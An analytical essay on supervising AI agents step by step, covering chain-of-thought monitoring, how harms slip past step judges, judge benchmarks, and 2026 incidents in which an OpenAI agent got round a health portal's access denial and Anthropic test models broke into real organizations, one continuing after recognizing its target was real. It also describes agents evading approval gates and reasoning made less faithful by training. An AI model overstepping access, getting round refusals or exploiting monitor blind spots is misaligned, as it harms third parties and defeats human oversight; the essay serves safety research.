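On November 22, Pachocki proposed that developers agree to limit how capable their models may become until they can better understand and monitor AI behavior. He suggested several milestones, including a successor to monitors that read chains of thought, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). No other developer had publicly agreed. According to Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, six people from the evaluation company Apollo Research will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will assess some of OpenAI's claims, including the claim that the reasoning behind any attempt to subvert OpenAI's safeguards would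 be detectable.

### Evidence or target

A developer who wants to use a model's reasoning as evidence about its decisions has to avoid rewarding the reasoning for what it appears to show. This is a serious difficulty for step scoring, which often rewards the reasoning itself.

How serious a problem unfaithful reasoning is depends on what the written step is for. A proof is correct or incorrect however the model arrived at it, so a proof scorer doesn't need it to be faithful, though a policy can still satisfy the scorer without solving the problem, as the earlier experiments showed. But "I checked who owns these files" is a report about something the agent did, and its value depends on whether it is true. Scoring steps is therefore much safer when the text is the work itself than when it describes work done elsewhere.

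Ought's scheme is somewhere in between. A misleading output could be approved there too, but Ought's limits on hidden computation leave less room for unwritten reasons. It is doubtful that developers could keep to such limits with models like Astra, because the newer models can do so much reasoning without writing it out.

Supporters of rewarding reasoning can answer that some loss of evidence may be worth accepting. Korbak and colleagues think process supervision might make models reason more safely and let people supervise tasks that are hard to evaluate. They think a developer could reasonably accept a small drop in monitorability for a large improvement in alignment, and they caution against committing unconditionally to preserving reasoning in its present form.

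This is a fair point in principle. In practice, the developer would need evidence other than the reasoning to show that behavior had improved, because the training has made the reasoning less reliable. Hidden tests might be enough for a programming task, but the storage job has no comparable check.

### Approving the action alone

Karnofsky's scheme largely avoids the conflict, because the auditor rates only the proposed action. If the agent proposes deleting a list of files, she can look at the files, consult the retention rules and ask the other teams. Her rating is no worse if the agent's private reasoning is misleading or missing. A separate monitor could still read the reasoning for warning signs, as long as its findings don't affect the reward.

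Keeping the AI's reasoning separate from what training rewards would take some discipline. Byrnes's auditor struggles because she lacks the context the AI has built up, and the obvious remedy is to let her read its reasoning. That might help her recognize a good proposal like Test C, which was based on an inference she couldn't follow. But once her approval depends on the reasoning, training rewards the reasoning too.

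The monitor can also influence training indirectly. If it catches the agent exploiting a flaw, developers can fix the flaw, which is usually good. But Korbak and colleagues note that over many training runs, this process may favor models whose misbehavior doesn't show up in their reasoning, because the flaws they exploit don't get fixed.

Approval doesn't protect the reasoning from spillover either. The auditor rewards proposals that look good to her, much as a grader rewards visible answers, and this can change the private reasoning because the same weights produce both. The scheme can work without faithful reasoning, but a company that wanted to keep the reasoning as a backup couldn't assume it would stay informative. If the auditor needs more context, it would be safer to ask the agent for evidence she can check herself, such as the names of the people it consulted before putting a folder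 on the list.

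## Where omissions go when an agent acts on the world

The auditor can call the people the storage agent says it consulted, but if it consulted nobody and she doesn't think to ask, she sees only a reasonable-looking list of old folders. Critics can therefore object that process-based supervision just moves omissions from the outcome measure to the steps. The objection is partly right, and how far it holds depends on how training affects the things nobody scores.

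### How an effect escapes a step judge

A *step judge* is a person or model that scores an agent's steps one at a time. An effect can escape the judge in at least four ways. In the storage job, they might look like this:

- *A check never made.* The agent never asks who owns a folder. The judge scores the steps in front of her, and the missing question isn't one of them.
- *An effect inside a tool call.* The agent runs a cleanup program, which reports that it removed 212 files. The program also removed the backup copies, but the report leaves them out.
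- *Harm from several steps together.* In March, the agent cuts the time for which the system keeps deleted files from a year to a week, because nobody has restored one lately. In April, it deletes the archive, because anyone who needs it can restore it. Each step has a sensible reason, but together they destroy the archive.
- *A false belief that agent and judge share.* Both think the agent is working on a test copy of the storage system, but it is the real one.

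A judge who sees the whole run is more likely to catch harmful combinations. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An expert argued in a comment published by Scimex, a science news site, that the danger had developed through a sequence of actions, so people need to evaluate everything an agent does in a run. That seems right, although several of those actions would have looked bad individually. The March and April decisions are harder to catch because neither looks bad on its own. MONA wouldn't reward the agent for setting up such a pair, but the agent could still produce one by accident.

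Long runs also make it easier to lose a check that somebody did ask for. Agents that work for hours have to compress their records. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on such agents, reports a finding that this compression can erase safety rules given at the start of the run. The compression keeps what the task needs, and a rule about asking owners may not come up again until the agent breaks it. If the judge reads the same compressed record, she won't know about the rule either.

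### Nine units of effort

The following example is invented, not taken from the literature. Suppose the storage agent has nine units of effort to divide among finding savings (s), justifying its choices (j) and checking who owns the files (o). The true value of its work is

√s + √j + √o

Each additional unit of effort spent on an item helps less than the one before, so neglecting any item is wasteful. The reward is the same sum, but only over the items that somebody scores. The table shows the division of effort that earns the most reward.

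| What training scores | Saving | Justification | Ownership check | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saving | 9 | 0 | 0 | 3.00 |
| Saving and justification | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0 | 4.24 |
| All three | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5.20 |

Scoring the justification raises the true value from 3.00 to 4.24, but the agent puts no effort into the ownership check in either of the first two rows. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem about incomplete rewards describes the same pressure, which is present here even though one of the scored items is reasoning. For this version of the job, the critics are right that changing the method doesn't remove the omission.

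Now suppose that each item is a separate step with its own three units, which the agent can't spend elsewhere, and that training is myopic. The agent learns to spend all three units on the saving and all three on the justification. Nobody scores the check, so training leaves the agent's effort on it at its initial level.

| Ownership check | Units spent on it after training | True value |
|---|---|---|
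| Unscored, and the agent initially spends three units | 3 | 5.20 |
| Unscored, and the agent initially spends one unit | 1 | 4.46 |
| The reviewer rewards skipping it | 0 | 3.46 |

The last row could arise if the reviewer gives a bonus for finishing quickly. The result is then worse than the 4.24 in the earlier table, because the agent can't use the spare units for anything else.

Separate budgets aren't enough without myopic training. A careful ownership check will find people who want to keep their files, which reduces the saving. If the later saving can reinforce the check step, as in ordinary reinforcement learning, training favors less thorough checks even though the two steps don't share an effort budget.

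Myopic training isn't enough either if one step contains too much. Suppose the agent has six units to split between writing the justification and checking ownership in a single step. If the reviewer scores only the justification, the agent spends all six units on it, and the true value falls to 4.18.

Training therefore drives out an omitted item when it competes with a scored one within the optimization horizon. The two may compete for effort, or the omitted item may reduce a later reward. Without such competition, the omitted item stays at about its level before training. This is an advantage of myopic training, but it only preserves whatever care the agent already takes. An agent that learned from the habits of careful administrators might start with three units of checking, while another might start with none.

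The example also simplifies how neural networks learn. The same weights produce every step, so an agent that learns to be quick in one step may become hasty in the others. Training could therefore weaken an unscored check without directly rewarding the agent for skipping it.

### How well judges rate agents' steps

The example assumes that judges are right about the items they do score. Two benchmarks from 2026 suggest that they are often wrong when they judge agents. Both test how well language models judge other models that use tools, such as search engines and file systems.

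Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProcessBench*, collected 1,000 runs by five models on 200 tasks. The tasks included answering questions from Wikipedia, researching topics on the web, calling software functions, and helping customers under a company's rules. Two people independently labeled each of the 8,509 steps, using three labels:

- +1 for a correct step that moves the task forward
- 0 for a reasonable step with little effect, such as visiting a web page that turns out to be unavailable
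- −1 for a wrong or harmful step, such as inventing evidence or breaking a stated policy

After a mistake, every later step that depends on it also gets −1 until the agent corrects it. The two people labeling the steps agreed on 89.1% of them and settled the rest by discussion.

*ToolPRMBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler test. The judge sees what has happened so far and has to choose between two possible next actions, one right and one wrong but plausible. There are 984 such pairs, and guessing would get about 50% right.

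| | AgentProcessBench | ToolPRMBench |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's task | Label every step in a run | Choose between two actions |
| Best score | 81.6% of steps | 78.6% of pairs |
| Best score for finding the first mistake | 65.8% of runs | Not tested |
| Separate label for side effects | No | No |

The 81.6%, from Gemini 3 Flash with its reasoning mode on, is less impressive than it looks. By the paper's counts, about 63% of the steps deserve +1, so a judge that approved everything would score about 63%. Some smaller models scored below that baseline. Judges generally gave +1 too readily. On the longest quarter of runs, their accuracy at finding the first mistake fell by 11 to 22 percentage points, depending on the judge.

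Neutral steps were the hardest to judge. Fan and colleagues explain that the value of such a step often becomes clear only later, for example when the agent uses what it found. They instruct judges to use only the information available at the time, much as MONA requires of approval. This is a problem for the ownership check, because asking a colleague about a folder can look like a pointless delay until she says she needs it.

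The researchers' own specialized scorer got the best result on ToolPRMBench, ahead of the best general-purpose model, Claude 4.5 Haiku, which got 75.1%. The scorer's lead comes entirely from one of the benchmark's four sources of tasks, where it got 86.4% and Haiku got 45.9%. The scorer had trained on other examples from that source, and it did no better than Haiku on the other three. Process reward models built for mathematics averaged between 51% and 53%, so their mathematical training helped them very little here.

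Neither benchmark does much to test whether judges notice harm to outsiders. In AgentProcessBench, "harmful" mainly means that a step sets the task back or breaks a stated rule. If no rule protected the archive, deleting it would probably count as progress toward a smaller bill. Fan and colleagues mention an earlier benchmark, AgentRewardBench, in which experts do assess side effects, but for whole runs instead of individual steps.

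ToolPRMBench also tends to leave out such harm because of how Li and colleagues collected the wrong actions. For some pairs, they asked a model for an alternative to a known good action but never carried it out, so nobody saw what it would have done. For others, they let the agent finish the task and kept only the runs that failed the task's own success test, so they would have discarded a run that reached its goal while destroying something else.

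AgentProcessBench gives a mild example of how scoring steps can favor omissions. The weakest of the five agents completed the fewest tasks but had a relatively high share of good steps, because it tended to give up early on difficult tasks and the work it left undone didn't count as bad steps. A judge can still catch some missing work by marking down the step that needed it. In one of the paper's examples, the agent wrongly accepts a user's claim without using a tool to verify it. To penalize that step, a judge has to know that the agent should have verified the claim.

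Imperfect step scores can still be useful. When DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning chose among eight attempts at each web research task by judging only final results, it picked a successful one 56.6% of the time. Using step scores to refine the choice raised this to 64.2%.

### Scoring actions that nobody can repeat

Developers need labels to train better judges, but labels are hard to produce for agents. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* points out that rollouts, which replay a task from the same point, don't work for irreversible actions such as sending an email or deleting a file. A developer could test deletions on a copy of the storage system, but the copy wouldn't include the people who need the files.

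The paper proposes a way to score steps without labels. It compares the probability of an action under the trained model, π\*, with its probability under an earlier version of the model, π_ref. The score is

β log(π\*(action) / π_ref(action))

where β is a constant that controls how closely training keeps the new model to the old one. Suppose training raises the probability of deleting a folder from 10% to 40% and lowers the probability of asking its owner from 20% to 5%. Deletion then scores about 1.39β and asking scores −1.39β.

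The researchers prove that, if training has found the best policy, this score equals the action's advantage, meaning how much better it is than the average action in that situation. They also report that it outperforms reward models trained for the purpose. But "better" here means better according to the reward used to train the model. If that reward was the monthly saving, the score favors deletion because training rewarded it. The method needs no labels, but it carries any omission in the old reward into the new step scores.

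### How mistakes add up

Even a very good judge is likely to make a mistake somewhere in a long run. Suppose a judge is right about each step 98% of the time, much better than any judge in the two benchmarks, and its mistakes are independent. The chance that it is right about all forty steps of a run is 0.98⁴⁰, or about 45%. To be right about the whole run 95% of the time, it would need to be right about each step 99.87% of the time.

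Most of the judge's mistakes concern steps that don't matter much, so 55% is not the share of runs that cause serious harm. If a run contains one harmful step, and the judge is as accurate on that step as on any other, the judge misses it only 2% of the time. The other mistakes may just waste a reviewer's time.

Treating errors as independent is also a convenient assumption, because a judge that doesn't know about the other teams will misjudge their files every time. Chen and colleagues call independent errors a "useful null model", a baseline for comparison, and say that research hasn't confirmed independence as a law. In the studies they review, long runs often either go well or go badly wrong, and researchers can't yet reliably predict which.

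Adding judges helps more if they differ from one another. The survey describes an experiment in which three different monitors beat three copies of the same monitor by a factor of 2.4, using the same computing power.

### The Medicare portal

On June 19, 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into non-public files on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened from documents released to parliament. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It had tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency before this.

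OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by August 12, after a retrospective review of billions of evaluation and training runs. It notified the agency responsible for the portal on September 10. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), OpenAI found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records, and said its models "took actions we did not intend". Australia's prime minister said the investigation would also examine why the government's systems hadn't detected the breach.

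According to BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal*, officials said the portal first denied the agent access and the agent then found a way around the restriction. A transcript would normally include both the refusal and what the agent did next, so a step judge could have had enough information to object without knowing what was in the files or whether anyone at the agency would notice.

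This case favors supervising steps over outcomes. A grader that looked only at the agent's answer about medical spending might have found it correct and rewarded the run. The agent also used three other government websites, and officials said its access to those was authorized. A judge could have told these visits apart from the breach by noticing the refusal, but a list of the websites would have helped much less.

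Nobody caught the step in time. BOL News reports that the incident happened while OpenAI was training models to answer questions about Australian health data and government spending. If training rewarded that run, it probably did so weeks before the security team recorded the incident. People can't read every run, since reading a billion at one minute each would take one person about 1,900 years without a break. OpenAI would need automated judges to review most of the runs, and the benchmarks above show how often those judges still make mistakes.

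### Real organizations in a simulated exercise

The incidents Anthropic disclosed on July 30, 2026 are harder for a step judge to assess. According to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), three of Anthropic's models gained unauthorized access to three real organizations' systems during security tests. Anthropic had asked the models to break into fictional targets and told them they were in a simulation with no internet access. But a misconfiguration that neither Anthropic nor its testing partner knew about gave the test machines internet access.

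A judge with the same information as the models would have shared their false belief that every system they could reach was part of the exercise and that breaking in was the assigned task. Under those assumptions, many of the harmful steps were good ones, so her review wouldn't have changed much.

As the runs went on, however, the models' written reasoning contained signs that something was wrong, and the models responded differently:

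- Claude Opus 4.7 recognized in all four of its runs that the target was real. It continued anyway, in two cases reasoning that the real company must be part of the exercise.
- Claude Mythos 5 considered whether it was on the real internet, and wrote that its plan would then be unacceptable. It talked itself back into believing in the simulation, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026.
- An internal research model concluded that its target was real and stopped, though only after it had broken in.

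A judge who read this reasoning could have paused the runs and asked someone to test the network. But she would have had to take the doubts seriously, and Anthropic points out that such tests often include realistic details on purpose. Reading the reasoning helps only if training hasn't made it less informative.

A judge could not have assessed some of the harm from the transcript. Software that Mythos 5 put online ran on 15 real systems, including one belonging to a security company that the model didn't know existed. The model interpreted the signs of this activity as part of the simulation. The judge could have objected to publishing the software at all, but she couldn't have listed who would be affected.

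Anthropic says it and its partner could have prevented the incidents, or made them less likely, by checking every route to the internet before the tests, monitoring the logs as the models worked, and reviewing transcripts more thoroughly. It also thinks that clearly stating which systems were off limits would probably have helped. The most important missing check was not a step in the models' runs, because the people who set up the test were responsible for checking the network, so process supervision would have had to include supervising them.

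Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found the problem in six. The two organizations it had reached hadn't noticed anything themselves. Anthropic's own assessment is that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That fits the research model better than Opus 4.7, which had correctly worked out that the target was real.

### Approval before the step runs

Supporters of process-based supervision can reply that these examples mostly describe judges who read about a step after it has been taken. In Karnofsky's scheme, an auditor sees a proposal before it runs, so besides giving it a low score, she can demand a missing check, refuse an irreversible action, or ask for a smaller step.

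Requiring a check makes the agent do something it might otherwise omit. The company could reject any deletion list that doesn't include a reply from each folder's owner. In the nine-unit example, this moves the job from the second row of the first table to the third, and the true value rises from 4.24 to 5.20. Somebody still has to think of the check, but she doesn't need to know about the archive, because the folder's owner can tell her about it.

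A rule against irreversible steps requires even less foresight. The agent could move files to a holding area for a year instead of deleting them, or draft an email for a person to send. This protects the archive even if everyone thinks it is useless, because the team that needs it in nine months can get it back. The rule is the supporters' best answer to the objection that omissions just move elsewhere, since it covers many effects that nobody has listed. However, the company saves less because it has to keep paying to store the files.

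Taking a smaller step helps when a proposal contains too much to judge at once. As with MONA, though, the auditor needs some idea of where the danger is.

These rules have to apply to every proposal, including those that nobody audits. Byrnes's version of Karnofsky's scheme lets unaudited proposals go ahead, so if the auditor sees 1% of deletions, the other 99% still happen. A company would therefore need a separate gate that holds every irreversible action until someone approves it.

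Chen and colleagues note that people can't review every action of an agent that runs unattended for a long time. Reviewing only the irreversible actions is more practical. If, for example, the storage agent made 200 proposals a day and five were irreversible, reviewing all of them for three minutes each would take ten hours. Reviewing only those five, even for twenty minutes each, would take less than two.

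The survey also describes a tiered oversight system for healthcare, modeled on nurses, physicians and specialists, that assigns each task to a tier based on its complexity. The lower tiers caught as many as 24% of individual agents' errors, and removing those tiers reduced safety more than any other change tested. A company that used a gate could therefore still benefit from cheap automated checks on everything else.

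The gate works only if the company knows which actions are irreversible. A cleanup program may delete backups without reporting it, so the company has to test its tools as well as read the agent's commands. The March and April decisions could also pass the gate. Changing how long the system keeps deleted files is easy to reverse, and the April deletion looks reversible to anyone who doesn't know about that change. The gate would have to check, at the moment of deletion, whether the system could still restore the files.

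The agent may also learn to avoid the gate. If the rule covers only deletion, the agent could replace a large file with an empty one and save just as much. Even MONA would reinforce this trick if the reward for the saving came in the same step.

The two incidents also show that checking for irreversible actions isn't enough. OpenAI found no evidence that its agent had deleted any data from the Medicare portal, so a rule against permanent deletion wouldn't have stopped the agent. A rule requiring it to get approval whenever it was denied access probably would have. In Anthropic's tests, an auditor who believed the environment was simulated would have thought that resetting the test machines could undo everything. She would have needed evidence about the network from someone other than the agent before it took its first step.
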